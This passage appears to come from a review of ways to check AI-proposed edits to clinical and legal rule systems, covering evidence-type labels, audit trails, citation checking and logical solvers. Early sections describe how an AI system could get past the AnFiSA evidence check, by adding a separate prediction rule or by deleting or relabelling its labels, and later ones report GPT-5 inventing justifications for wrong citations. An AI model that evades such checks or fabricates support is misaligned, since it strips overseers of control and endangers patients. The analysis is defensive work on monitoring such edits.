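The AI system can get around both tests by leaving the HGMD rule unchanged and putting a separate PolyPhen rule directly beneath it, with meta-predicates that correctly describe a computational prediction. The results are the same as with an "or", because in a cascade "include if A or B" is equivalent to "include if A" followed directly by "include if B". Separate rules are still better than adding PolyPhen to the HGMD rule, because a reviewer can easily see that one rule relies on prediction alone.

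Someone has to decide whether a prediction is enough to include a variant, though, and neither formula has a place for that decision. Bouzinier and colleagues seem aware of the need, since their list of what a new field would have to supply before using their system includes a statement of which evidence types are valid for which decisions.

### Who writes the labels

The meta-predicates protect against AI edits only if the AI system cannot change them. The paper states this requirement and leaves enforcement to whoever deploys the system. But the meta-predicates sit in the same script as the rules, so a model that can rewrite a rule's condition can normally rewrite or delete the meta-predicates too. Deleting them all would let any rule pass, because meta-predicates are optional and the formula is true of every rule when M is empty.

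The dictionary needs the same protection, because relabelling PolyPhen as clinical evidence at the scale of the variant would have much the same effect as loosening the rule's requirements. A simple safeguard would be to keep the meta-predicates and the dictionary in files that the model can't write to, and to reject any rule that has no meta-predicates.

New rules have no earlier meta-predicates to satisfy, so in the paper's workflow a geneticist and a bioinformatician write the meta-predicates together. The paper acknowledges that this is laborious and limits how far the method can scale. The model could write them faster, but they would then describe whatever variables it had picked, and the test would establish very little.

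The dictionary also depends on judgement. The 2026 version puts PolyPhen under population genetics because it infers a protein's tolerance for change from evolutionary conservation. The authors note that people commonly think of PolyPhen as a functional predictor, and use it to show why experts have to assign the labels. But a functional genetics label is also defensible, since their own description of that category includes "consequence predictions" and Bouzinier and colleagues had earlier listed PolyPhen among "functional effect predictors".

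The domain that the dictionary assigns to a tool can change whether an edited rule passes the test. The rule for loss-of-function variants requires the domain "functional genetics", the scale "variant in transcript" and bioinformatics inference. PolyPhen already has the last two. If an AI system replaced the loss-of-function check with a PolyPhen prediction, the edit would fail only because of PolyPhen's domain. It would pass if the dictionary filed PolyPhen under functional genetics.

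The paper gives allele frequency two different method labels. The table of example labels lists its method as statistical genetics, while the table that traces one variant through the protocol lists it as "Experimental, Other". In the paper's sample workflow, the allele-frequency rule requires statistical genetics, so the rule would pass with one label and fail with the other. This is probably a slip and would be easy to fix. Still, the system is supposed to have exactly one label per dimension, and its own designers were inconsistent about one of its most familiar variables.

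### What exists and what is planned

Bouzinier and colleagues report that the rule language, the dictionary, the lenient test and the software that runs the cascade have been used in practice to sort variants, and the software also records which rule decided each variant. However, they call the implementation of meta-predicates a proof of concept.

Exclusion constraints, which would list evidence that a rule must not use, are only planned. The paper sketches a rule for prescribing insulin that must not use a patient's postcode or type of insurance, and a rule for enrolling patients in a trial that must not use demographic data. Such a constraint would catch "or PolyPhen predicts damage", provided someone had thought to exclude PolyPhen or its domain. But a ban on postcode would not stop a rule from using the distance to the nearest clinic, which may reveal much the same information. A list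 of permitted evidence is safer because it also keeps out variables that nobody thought to exclude.

When the paper appeared, nobody had measured whether the system reduces errors. Both AI edits in the paper are invented, and the authors call for trials that compare error rates, audit efficiency and clinicians' confidence with and without the checks. No such trial seems to have followed. The authors say trials are impossible until the community adopts the approach. That may be true of a full clinical trial, but a single laboratory could insert a few hundred known faults in the 21-step protocol and count how many the software rejects.

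It could also include faults from real filters. Bouzinier and colleagues describe a woman in her twenties with signs of Stickler syndrome, a connective-tissue disease, whose earlier genetic tests had found nothing. An analyst using AnFiSA found a deletion of 87 DNA letters in one of the genes known to cause the disease. The academic laboratory that had sequenced her genome then discovered that a flaw in its own filter had removed the deletion before anyone could review it. It would be useful to know how many such flaws involve the wrong type of evidence, rather than wrong thresholds or missing exceptions, because the lenient test can catch only the first kind.

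### The guideline's evidence categories

The professional guideline for classifying variants already connects types of evidence to conclusions. Richards and colleagues sort evidence into eight categories: population data, computational predictions, laboratory studies of function, inheritance within families, mutations that neither parent carries, findings about the gene's other copy, entries in other databases, and everything else. Each criterion has a direction and a strength. For example, Ding Lab's *ACMG guideline*, a list of the criteria, uses BS3 (B for benign, S for strong) for well-established laboratory studies that show no damage to the protein.

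AnFiSA's labels don't include direction or strength, and the guideline has no separate label for scale. A checker that used both schemes could catch more errors. Checking direction would expose the reversed allele-frequency rule, because a variant being common in the population counts only towards "benign".

Pejaver and colleagues found that PolyPhen-2 never provides more than moderate evidence that a variant is pathogenic. In the points system that Mayo Foundation (2026) teaches, supporting evidence is worth 1 point and moderate evidence 2. PolyPhen-2 can therefore contribute at most 2 of the 6 points that "likely pathogenic" requires, whether an AI system adds it with an "or" or in a rule of its own. A rule set that only produces a shortlist, like AnFiSA's, could reasonably set a lower threshold, but someone would have to specify it.

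Given evidence strengths, a checker could also test some thresholds. Pejaver and colleagues worked out which scores from 13 prediction programs correspond to each strength. For REVEL, supporting evidence of pathogenicity starts at 0.644, moderate at 0.773 and strong at 0.932. The cut-off of 0.7 in rule 4 of the teaching cascade is in the supporting range, and an edit that lowered it to 0.6 would admit variants whose scores are not evidence of pathogenicity. A checker could look up these ranges automatically, but only for calibrated variables. A single cut-off for all genes also has the problems already seen with MSH2.

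The guideline also gives reason to doubt the rule that AnFiSA protected in the HGMD example. A "DM" tag is someone else's conclusion, perhaps based partly on computational predictions, so labelling it clinical evidence may hide its basis. The 2015 guideline has a criterion, PP5, for variants that a reputable source reports as pathogenic without making the evidence available. According to Laner (2026), the working group on the next version set out to reconsider whether PP5 is appropriate and to prevent double counting of evidence.

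That next version may offer the closest alternative to meta-predicates. According to ACMG (2025), it keeps the five classes, from benign to pathogenic, but bases them on points. ClinGen's *ACMGv4 Variant Pathogenicity Profile* is a draft machine-readable format for recording such a classification. Evidence goes into three main branches: observations of people, the specificity of the gene to the disease, and functional and predictive data. Within each branch, the software adds up the points and applies a cap. In the worked example, observations of affected people add up to 5.5 points but count as only 5. A cap limits how much one type of evidence can contribute, whereas a meta-predicate in AnFiSA only requires that type to be present.

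However, a cap applies to the classification of a single variant and does not check edits to the scoring rules. The draft is also unfinished. The three main branches in its example score 9, 4 and 7, which add up to 20, but the draft gives the total as 16 without explanation. As late as July, ClinGen's *All v4 Pilot Calculator UI News* (2026) records a new cap on evidence about splicing, the step in which a cell cuts and joins a gene's message. A checker built on the draft would need frequent updates.

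Some people will also disagree with the weight that the new rules give each type of evidence. In the trial of the draft by Biesecker and colleagues, one missense variant had only predictive data, which pointed weakly towards "benign". All 26 classifications were "likely benign", as the organisers expected, but 42.3% of the curators disagreed with that result even though they had applied the rules correctly.

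### Checking evidence in each case

Checking evidence in individual cases has some experimental support. In *DECIS*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system that diagnoses types of strabismus, or misaligned eyes, from photographs of a patient looking in nine directions. An image classifier ranks the possible diagnoses. A vision-language model, which can interpret both pictures and text, then checks whether the photographs show the abnormalities expected for the top diagnosis under clinical rules. If they don't, the system moves on to the next diagnosis.

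This check is also partly lenient. The classifier produces two heatmaps of the image regions it relied on, and only one has to agree with the visible abnormalities, because some types of strabismus show up better in one map than in the other. But the comparison with the clinical rules is compulsory, so a diagnosis that contradicts them fails even if a heatmap agrees with the abnormalities. AnFiSA's test has no such compulsory part.

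The researchers tested the system on about 107 patients from one eye hospital. It diagnosed 75.7% of them correctly without the check and 92.5% with it, a difference of roughly 18 patients. This is better evidence than any available for meta-predicates, but the test evaluated a check on diagnoses rather than on rules. DECIS assumes its rules are correct and checks each diagnosis against them, so if an AI system had introduced a mistake into a rule, the check could reject correct diagnoses.

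## Audit trails for sources, versions and decisions

A rule can use the right type of evidence and still cite a guideline that does not exist, or one that its publisher has since corrected. Detecting these errors requires an audit trail, a stored record of where a rule came from, who changed it and which rule decided each case. An organisation can have one of these three records without the others. A laboratory may know which rule excluded a variant last March, but not who wrote that rule or what its threshold was before. Such gaps are easy to miss while results look good. *Correct Is Not Governed* (2026) points out that an AI agent can take the expected action based on a draft or an expired waiver, and ordinary measures of success will count the action as correct.

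### Tracing a rule to its source

*Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) describes a system that turns legislation into eligibility rules, such as those for British citizenship. Aethis, the company that makes the system, is piloting it in UK immigration work, where solicitors review its results and make the decisions. All three authors are affiliated with Aethis, so they have an interest in the system doing well.

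A language model writes the rules from legislation and official guidance, which it receives in tagged pieces. For example, one paragraph of the British Nationality Act 1981 has the tag BNA1981#Schedule1/P1.1. The model is instructed to attach the relevant tags to every criterion. Software then looks up each tag and, if it exists, stores the document, the section and a direct quotation with the criterion. When the system assesses an applicant, it returns these citations with the answer, so a solicitor can trace the result to the criterion and then to the clause.

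This lookup guards well against invented sources, because a tag that doesn't exist can't resolve. But it only confirms that the clause exists. One citizenship requirement in the paper exempts people aged 65 or over. If the model wrote "60 or over" and attached the correct tag, the lookup would succeed, and the software would store the wrong rule with a genuine quotation from the clause.

If the model gives no tag, or one that doesn't exist, the software falls back on text similarity. It converts the rule and the source passages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and picks the passage closest to the rule. This is weaker evidence than a direct citation. The missing or invalid tag is a warning that the rule may have no source, but there is always a closest passage, even for an invented rule. Unless the software requires a minimum similarity, it will hide that warning by giving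 the rule a normal-looking citation. A rule and its exception also tend to use similar words, and Simpson and colleagues accept that the fallback may sometimes pick a closely related but incorrect clause.

The paper argues that the model's own citations are more reliable than later matching, because the model can identify which source it used. This is doubtful. The model that added a creatinine cut-off of 30 to a kidney-injury query had been given the full definition, and a model could still cite the nearest relevant clause for such a number. The paper doesn't measure how often either method finds the right clause. The trail should at least mark which citations came from the fallback matching, so reviewers can check those first.

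### Checking whether the source supports the rule

Someone still has to compare the rule with the clause, and a second language model is an obvious candidate. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested how well models make this kind of comparison with legal citations. Verma took real citations from US court opinions and legal briefs and corrupted them, either by substituting a different case or by changing only the page number within the same case. The models then received the passage and the cited text and had to judge whether the cited text supported the passage.

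When the citation pointed to an unrelated case, the 14 model configurations caught 93–100% of the errors. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37–61% in court opinions and 52–83% in briefs. In one example, a court had quoted an earlier case on how to read statements in context. Verma changed the page number so that the citation led to a passage about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and wrote that the page "explicitly says" something about context, which it does not. GPT-5 invented a justification like this for about two-thirds of the errors it missed.

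A citation to the wrong page is a reasonable proxy for a rule that cites the neighbouring clause. Suppose a rule set has 100 citations, 10 of which point to the wrong part of the right document. At the rates measured for court opinions, Claude Opus 4.6 would find about four of the 10 and wrongly flag about four of the other 90. GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning would find six and wrongly flag about 12. Telling the models to check the specific page led them to find more errors but also to reject more correct citations. Newer models may do better, although in the study Opus 4.6 found fewer wrong pages than the older Claude Sonnet 4.

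*Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) found that misrepresented content was the hardest citation error for every tested system to detect. In *GANDR* (2026), an AI tool labelled legal claims as supported, partly supported, unsupported or miscited. Its labels matched those of two law-trained annotators only 45.8% of the time, but the tool and the annotators often agreed that a claim had a problem and disagreed only about what the problem was.

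*Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which checks clinical claims against quotations, distinguishes claims that overstate a point in the quotation from claims that add a point the quotation doesn't mention. This distinction would also help a human reviewer. A rule that exempts everyone over 65 overstates a clause that lets officials exempt them. A creatinine cut-off that the source document doesn't mention is an addition, and it is easier to find because a reviewer can search the document for the number.

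### Why the system turns rules into code

A simpler system would give the model the legislation and let it decide each case directly. Simpson and colleagues tested this and found that models had trouble with nested exceptions, where one exception cancels another. Their clearest example is an invented law on spacecraft crews. Applicants need at least 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence (A). People aged 60 or over are exempt (B), unless the mission is orbital (C). Anyone with at least 1,000 flight hours is exempt regardless (D). An applicant therefore meets the requirement if:

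A ∨ (B ∧ ¬C) ∨ D

A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence fails A and B but satisfies D, so they qualify. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each got this case wrong in all three runs. Opus 4.6 failed seven of the 68 spacecraft cases, and when the researchers ran each of those seven another ten times, it failed all 70 runs. Adding a warning about exceptions to the prompt made its results worse overall. Wrongful refusals fell from seven to four, but the model also approved 20 applicants who didn't qualify.

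The full test had 225 cases. The leading models made no mistakes on the 99 cases about real citizenship requirements, which have simpler exceptions. In April, the researchers reran the spacecraft and construction insurance cases with the same prompts, adding more insurance cases.

| Model | Spacecraft, March | Spacecraft, April | Insurance, March | Insurance, April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 68 of 68 | Not re-tested | 56 of 58 | 74 of 74 |
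| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61 of 68 | 67 of 68 | Not tested | 74 of 74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62 of 68 | 60 of 68 | Not tested | 72 of 74 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Not tested | 68 of 68 | Not tested | 74 of 74 |

Most of the failures had disappeared, under the same model names and without any announced change. The researchers then wrote 20 harder insurance cases, and GPT-5.4 with a little reasoning got all of them right. Accuracy is therefore no longer the main argument for code. Simpson and colleagues worry that a model's behaviour can change between the day someone certifies it and the day it decides a case. Compiled rules give the same answer to the same facts every time and leave an exact record of which conditions held.

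The compiled rules scored 100% on all 225 cases, but this is weak evidence about rules written by AI. The score measured agreement with the same formal rules that the software was running, and no language model had written them. In a more informative test, Aethis's model wrote rules for nine tasks from LegalBench, a public set of legal problems, and a model extracted the facts of each case for the rules to process. This method got 94.8% of 949 cases right, compared with 92.6% for Opus 4.7 and 91.8% for Sonnet 4.6 working directly. Its lead over those two models was not statistically significant on the six tasks that the researchers had picked at random.

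### What a version entry needs

The same paper unintentionally shows why keeping versions matters. An earlier draft reported that GPT-5.4, set to low reasoning, got only 7 of 11 insurance cases right. When the authors repeated the test, the model got all 11 right, and they couldn't find a saved script that had produced the first figure. They suspected a fault in the test but couldn't rule out a change in the model, so they withdrew the finding. They couldn't repeat their test of GPT-5.3 because OpenAI had retired the model.

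When an auditor reviews a machine-proposed edit a year later, the model may no longer be available, or it may not propose the same edit again. The audit trail entry therefore has to contain enough information to reconstruct the decision without rerunning the model.

| Part of the entry | What to store | What it lets an auditor do |
|---|---|---|
| The edit | The full rule set before and after, including the order of the rules | Run an old case through both versions |
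| The evidence | The source and its version, or the cases that prompted the edit | See whether someone later corrected the source or a label |
| The proposing model | Its exact version, settings, input and output | Tell a misread document from an invented number |
| The tests | The test cases, the code and all results, including failures | Repeat the tests, and see what they left out |
| The approver | Who accepted the edit, when, and what they had seen | Ask the person responsible |

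*AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) has a similar list for decisions a model makes during an experiment, which includes the exact input as well as the model version. The input is easy to neglect but probably matters more, because without it nobody can tell whether the model failed to apply an exception or never received it. *Quantitative Evidence Mining for Plausibility-Aware Biomedical AI* (2026) recommends recording the version of a source separately from the version of the model that read it, because either can change alone. For example, a journal may retract an article while the model stays the same.

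Sources also go out of date without anyone retracting them. A rule that still used the old LOEUF cut-off after gnomAD's update would have had a good citation. Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *AI-Assisted Engineering Should Track the Epistemic Status and Temporal Validity*, propose giving each piece of evidence an expiry date, after which someone must recheck the evidence, retire the decision based on it or explain why the decision is still valid. They reviewed 62 design decisions in two of their own software projects and found that 14 had expired evidence within two months. That figure depends heavily on the expiry dates they chose, which allowed an average of 53 days, and expired evidence isn't necessarily wrong. For a rule that depends on a database, the next release would be a more sensible trigger for rechecking than a fixed number of days.

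Gilda and Gilda also insist that whoever approves a decision must be outside the process that generated it. Otherwise a model could cite its own earlier output as support. Recording who approved each decision lets reviewers check this. *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (2026) shows that a standard format, W3C PROV, can link each piece of a document to the model version that drafted it and the person who approved it.

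#### A diagnosis system with versioned rules

*Uncertainty Reasoning with Large Language Models for Explainable Disease Diagnosis* (Fan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps some of these records. It scores each disease by adding up weights for the patient's symptoms. Clinicians can add exceptions or adjust the weights, which the software also adjusts automatically when it ranks a wrong disease above the right one.

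Suppose a patient has four symptoms, and the right disease scores 1.2 while a wrong one scores 1.3. If the software requires the right disease to lead by at least 0.1, that disease is 0.2 short. The software divides the shortfall by twice the number of symptoms, which gives 0.025. It adds 0.025 to each of the four weights for the right disease and subtracts it from each of the four for the wrong one, so the scores become 1.3 and 1.2. One patient has changed eight weights, and if that patient's recorded diagnosis was mistaken, all eight have moved in the wrong direction.

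Every update creates a time-stamped snapshot of the whole rule base. A comparison tool highlights which rules and weights differ between two snapshots, so a clinician can investigate why the system's diagnosis for a patient has changed. This covers the first row of the table well. But the paper doesn't describe a field for recording the case that triggered an update, the tests run on the update or the person who approved it. It also describes no approval step for automatic updates, and the system always uses the latest snapshot. An auditor could see that a weight fell from 0.4 to 0.375 but couldn't find the patient whose case caused the change. The experiments measured diagnoses, explanations and cost, so they don't show whether the version history helps anyone find a mistake.

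### Following one variant through the cascade

A cascade is most useful for recording individual decisions, because exactly one rule decides each case. Bouzinier and colleagues demonstrate this with a single missense variant in the gene OBSCN, a change from C to T at position 228,287,879 on chromosome 1. The variant comes from a public reference genome, sequenced along with the genomes of both parents. They condense the 21 steps of AnFiSA's working protocol into 14 and label each step with its evidence type.

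| Steps | Test | Action if true | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Poor sequencing quality, or a masked repetitive region | Reject | False |
| 3–4 | Flagged by software that looks for new mutations or for changes in copy number | Select | False |
| 5–8 | Common in gnomAD or in one population, or found there in someone with no normal copy | Reject | False |
| 9 | Outside the coding regions and unlikely to affect splicing | Reject | False |
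| 10–11 | Benign according to ClinVar or trusted laboratories | Reject | False |
| 12–13 | Fits a pattern of inheritance with two identical copies, or through the X chromosome | Select | False |
| 14 | Compound heterozygous | Select | True |

Compound heterozygous means the person has two different variants in the same gene, one on each copy, so both copies may fail to work properly. The variant is on the shortlist only because of step 14. None of the rejection tests excluded it, but the default would have if step 14 had been false.

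The published trace leaves out details an auditor would want. It gives only true or false for each step, so a reader can't tell whether the variant was far below the frequency limit or just under it. Bouzinier and colleagues say the software does record the actual values. The table also doesn't name the second OBSCN variant, although step 14 depends on it. If the second variant were a sequencing error, the selection would be wrong, and the first variant's trace wouldn't show it.

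The trace also has to refer to the exact version of the rules. Step 14 in the table is step 21 in the software, and adding a rule near the top would change the number again. The table describes the main frequency test as "0.01 or more", while the paper's code for the same step has "more than 0.01". Only a variant at exactly 0.01 would get a different result from the code than the table suggests. A trace should therefore store the condition the software ran, not a description of it.

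The protocol shortlisted 55 of this genome's variants and rejected 5,628,698, so most of the decisions an auditor might need to examine are rejections. AnFiSA lets a user enter any variant and see which rule decided it, but the user has to know which variant to enter. Users can also see how many variants each step removes and examine those variants as a group. This is a better way to find a faulty filter, such as the one that removed the deletion in the woman with signs of Stickler syndrome.

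Few records of real decisions are this detailed, and some cite a rule without explaining why it applied. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) examined 25 statements that online platforms had published to explain restrictions on a user's content or account. In 18 of them, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule. The sample is small, and a language model graded the statements, though Brandes checked the grades.

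### What a complete trail cannot show

Software can only partly check whether a record is complete. Brandes took three invented decision records and made 164 faulty copies, each with one defect. An ordinary format check rejected all 51 copies that lacked a required section and none of the other 113, many of which had the right sections with nothing useful in them. Stricter checks can catch empty fields and contradictory dates, but software that reads only the log can't tell whether an entry is true. For example, it can't detect that a reviewer named in the log never opened the edit.

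*AuditWeave* (2026) distinguishes between reconstructing the evidence behind a conclusion and proving that nobody altered the record afterwards. Tamper-proofing helps with the second, but it also preserves entries that were false when they were made. To confirm an entry, an auditor needs evidence from outside the log, such as the cited document or a separate record that the approver doesn't control.

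Even a complete and accurate audit trail doesn't establish that the rule was right. The entry for rule 1 of the teaching cascade could accurately record the geneticist's reasoning, the test results and the name of a qualified approver. For a patient with two copies of the HFE variant Cys282Tyr, the trace would correctly record that rule 1 excluded the variant as too common, but the patient's report would still leave out a known cause of hemochromatosis.

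## Logical checks for contradictions, gaps and unintended changes

By comparing conditions, a program can find some faults before anyone runs the rules on a case, such as two rules that give opposite answers to the same case or a rule that can never decide anything. It can also compare a rule set before and after an edit proposed by AI, and either prove that the two versions always agree or produce a case on which they differ. These checks don't need labelled cases, but they can't show whether an answer is right.

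| Property | Meaning | Example in the teaching cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Two rules hold for the same case and assign different actions | Rules 1 and 4, for a common variant with a REVEL score of 0.8 |
| Redundancy | Deleting the rule changes no outcome | A new last rule that excludes variants with a REVEL score below 0.3, which the default excludes anyway |
| Unreachable rule | Earlier rules decide every case that meets its condition | "Include if the frequency is above 0.05 and ClinVar lists the variant as pathogenic", placed below rule 1 |
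| Uncovered case | No rule holds | None, because the default applies to everything left over |
| Equivalence | Two versions give every case the same outcome | Rules 2 and 3 in either order |

In a cascade, a contradiction between rules can be intentional. If rules 1 and 4 both match a case, rule 1 applies because it comes first, and this is how a cascade expresses exceptions. A checker that reported every such overlap as an error would soon annoy its users. The default also hides gaps, because it gives an answer even for cases that nobody thought about, so a more useful check is to list the kinds of case that reach the default and ask an expert whether they belong there.

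### Rule checkers in the 1980s

Programs for these checks date from the era of expert systems, which applied rules that engineers wrote with the help of specialists. *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems* (Preece) traces the programs to a checker for ONCOCIN, a Stanford system that advised doctors on chemotherapy. *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* (Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, 1982) described the checker.

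The checker collected all the rules that set the same value, such as the dose of one drug in one treatment, and tabulated every combination of their conditions. One example has seven rules and three conditions: whether the patient's blood counts allow a full dose, whether this is the first cycle of chemotherapy, and whether it is the first cycle after significant radiation. These conditions make eight combinations. Two rules gave the same dose for one combination, and no rule covered two others. For patients with low blood counts in a later cycle just after radiation, one rule reduced the dose because of the blood counts and another did not.

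An expert decided which of the program's flags were real errors. The program once proposed a missing rule for a combination that made no medical sense. The discussion that followed showed that several yes-or-no variables were really different values of a single variable.

Later checkers covered more kinds of fault. Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues (1987), in *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness*, added checks for circular chains of rules and for conclusions that no rule could reach. EVA, another Lockheed checker, let users declare two conclusions incompatible, such as "male" and "pregnant", and then searched for inputs from which the rules would conclude both. These searches were slow, and Preece reports that a tool called KB-Reducer needed 10 hours of computing time for 570 rules.

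Preece and Shinghal, in *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification*, ran a checker called COVER on five systems that their developers had already tested and delivered, and it still found errors. One NASA rule for diagnosing faults required a control called "aah" to be off while the gyro was on, which is impossible, so the rule could never apply. It should have had "aah on". COVER also raised false alarms. In a Bell Canada system, it reported a missing rule for the case where a fuse had not blown but the user had replaced it anyway.

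The most useful checks also required the least work. One example is looking up whether a variable can ever take the value that a condition tests for. The same lookup would catch the misspelled "stop_gain" in an AnFiSA rule. Bouzinier and colleagues list the lack of such a check among their system's limitations.

There is less evidence on how many faults logical checks miss. Preece's *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods in Knowledge Engineering* reviews an experiment in which researchers planted faults in a 41-rule system for chip manufacturing. A basic checker found 38% of the faults planted in the specification and 27% of those planted in the design. Testing by hand found a much larger share, but the system was small enough for testers to try every possible case. The checker could compare rules only in pairs, so a modern tool should find more faults. It could still miss a wrong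 threshold, because that kind of error usually breaks no rule of logic.

### How a solver searches for a case

Modern checkers often use a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true. A "theory" here is a body of background knowledge, such as arithmetic. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, an introduction to the subject, explains that most solvers combine a search through true and false values with a separate check on the arithmetic.

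Take the unreachable rule for common pathogenic variants. It can decide a case only if some variant meets its condition and gets past rule 1. With f for the allele frequency, the solver has to satisfy:

¬(f > 0.01) ∧ (f > 0.05) ∧ (ClinVar = "Pathogenic")

The solver first replaces each comparison with a letter and ignores its meaning, which leaves ¬p ∧ q ∧ r. This formula is true when p is false and q and r are true. The arithmetic part then translates that answer back into comparisons and finds that f would have to be at most 0.01 and also above 0.05, which is impossible. The solver therefore adds the fact that q implies p and searches again, and now no combination works. Because the solver has ruled out every possible variant, not just a sample, this proves that the rule can never decide a case.

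To compare two versions of a rule set, the solver searches for a case that one version includes and the other excludes. If it finds one, it returns the case's values for a reviewer to examine. If none exists, the versions are equivalent. The same search can help map the affected region of an edit, which is the set of cases whose outcome the edit can change.

Researchers use solvers to screen rules written by AI. In *Equality saturation theory exploration à la carte* (2026), language models wrote 977 candidate rules for rewriting program code, and a solver found 36 of them unsound. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) describes a system that extracts rules from policy documents and uses a solver to check for rules that would both require and forbid the same thing in overlapping situations.

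A solver needs exact conditions, like those in the compiled immigration rules, and can't process rules written in plain English. A language model can, but it is a poor substitute for a solver. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026), a model reported 221 inconsistencies between rules, but only three were real. When the model had to describe, for each one, a concrete situation in which the two rules conflicted and argue that nothing in the context resolved the conflict, it reported 13, of which five were real.

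Running a case can also reveal a conflict that a model overlooks. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 five attempts each to name the existing rule that conflicted with a new one, and neither succeeded. Rerunning a stored input exposed the conflict immediately, because the result changed from 29.75 to an error message. The test covered only one conflict, so it does not show how often models miss them.

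### A tree and a cascade that disagree

The teaching cascade and the nested tree from which Bouzinier and colleagues derive it disagree about a few loss-of-function variants. Writing both as formulas shows exactly which ones. There are five tests:

- F: the allele frequency is above 0.01
- L: the variant is loss-of-function
- P: the gene's pLI is above 0.9
- C: ClinVar lists the variant as "Pathogenic"
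- R: the REVEL score is above 0.7

The tree tests F first and excludes common variants. It then splits the rest by L. Loss-of-function variants need P or C to get in, and all others need R. The tree therefore includes a variant if:

¬F ∧ ((L ∧ (P ∨ C)) ∨ (¬L ∧ R))

The cascade includes it if:

¬F ∧ ((L ∧ (P ∨ C)) ∨ R)

The cascade has lost the ¬L in front of R. Five tests have 32 combinations of true and false, and the two versions disagree on exactly one of them:

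¬F ∧ L ∧ ¬P ∧ ¬C ∧ R

A solver might return a stop-signal variant with a frequency of 0.00002, a pLI of 0.4, no ClinVar entry and a REVEL score of 0.8. The tree sends it down the loss-of-function branch, where it fails both tests, and excludes it. In the cascade, it falls past rules 1 to 3 and rule 4 includes it. To restore the tree's logic, rule 4 needs one more condition:

`if (REVEL_score > 0.7 and Most_Severe_Consequence not in LOF_SET)`

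If someone declared that no loss-of-function variant has a REVEL score, just as EVA's users declared "male" and "pregnant" incompatible, the solver would report that the tree and the cascade are equivalent. But the declaration would be false. A variant can be loss-of-function in one transcript and missense in another, and the rule's variable records only the most severe effect, so a variant recorded as loss-of-function can still have a REVEL score.

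Variants on which the two versions disagree are probably rare. Each person has about 200 probable loss-of-function variants, but many of these could never have a REVEL score, including every frameshift, which inserts or deletes letters. For the versions to disagree on one of the rest, it would have to be missense in another transcript, score above 0.7, be uncommon, and have neither a high pLI nor a "Pathogenic" label. Most genomes probably contain very few such variants or none, although nobody seems to have counted them. A test on a few hundred known variants could easily miss the difference, whereas the solver doesn't depend on how common a case is.

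The solver doesn't show which version is better. A geneticist might well prefer the cascade's answer here, because a variant that cuts one transcript short and probably damages another seems worth reviewing. But that should be a deliberate choice, not a side effect of tidying the code.

### Why some trees need an extra variable

The paper describes its cascade as having the structure of a unate cascade. Strictly defined, a unate cascade tests one variable per rule. "Unate" means that each test can change the outcome in only one direction. If changing a test from false to true turns "exclude" into "include" for one case, it must never turn "include" into "exclude" for another.

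The tree breaks this requirement. For a rare variant with a pLI of 0.95 and a low REVEL score, being loss-of-function changes the outcome from "exclude" to "include". For a rare variant with a pLI of 0.4, no ClinVar entry and a REVEL score of 0.8, being loss-of-function changes the outcome from "include" to "exclude". No sequence of single tests on the five original variables can reproduce both changes.

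Defining an extra variable, D, for "not loss-of-function, and REVEL above 0.7" solves this. The strict cascade is then: exclude if F, include if D, exclude if not L, include if P, include if C, and otherwise exclude. Each step has one test, and the cascade gives the same results as the tree.

Bouzinier and colleagues acknowledge that some trees need additional variables, but they give no procedure for recognising them. Their own example is such a tree. The cascade they print fits the strict form only because it omits a condition, which changes the logic. AnFiSA lets a rule combine several tests with "and", so anyone can convert a tree safely by writing one rule for each path and keeping every condition on it. This makes the rules longer, and a person or an AI system might drop a condition to shorten them. An equivalence check after the conversion would detect the change.

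### Revising driving rules against a simulator

Logical checks can also determine whether a model's revision is accepted. *Grammar-Constrained Refinement of Safety Operational Rules Using Language in the Loop* (Gaaloul, Ghazal and colleagues, 2026) tests this on rules that predict whether a simulated car will meet a safety requirement. When its condition is true, a "pass" rule predicts success and a "fail" rule predicts failure. When its condition is false, a rule makes no prediction.

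The method starts with a drive for which a rule made the wrong prediction. Software changes the drive's inputs and reruns the simulator until it finds the smallest change that produces the predicted result. It measures the size of a change by adding up how far each input moved. The altered drive is called a counterfactual, and together the two drives show roughly where the rule's boundary should be. This step requires a simulator, so it would not work for rules about hospital patients, whose cases can't be rerun with, for example, slightly lower blood pressure.

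A language model then receives the rule, both drives and a grammar, which allows comparisons between variables, numbers and simple arithmetic, joined by "and" or "or". It proposes a small revision, which must meet three conditions:

1. No pass rule and fail rule may apply to the same drive. An SMT solver looks for overlaps.
2. Rules that agreed with the recorded drives before must still agree with them.
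3. The revised rule must have fewer mismatches with the recorded results.

If a revision fails, the model tries again.

The researchers used 198 random drives, each run once, in which the car was required to stay in its lane. The original pass rule came from genetic programming, a method that evolves rules by repeated variation and selection, and it misclassified 27 drives. All eight model variants revised the rule so that it classified every drive correctly. But the researchers counted errors on the same 198 drives that had guided the revisions, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how the revised rules would perform on new drives.

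They also scored the revisions from 0 to 1, partly using expert ratings. In the table, "validity" is the share of a rule's comparisons that experts considered justified by the data and the car's stated operating conditions.

| Model variant | Validity | Clarity of explanation | Smallness of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek Normal | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
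| Qwen3 Max | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5 Instant | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek DeepThinking | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
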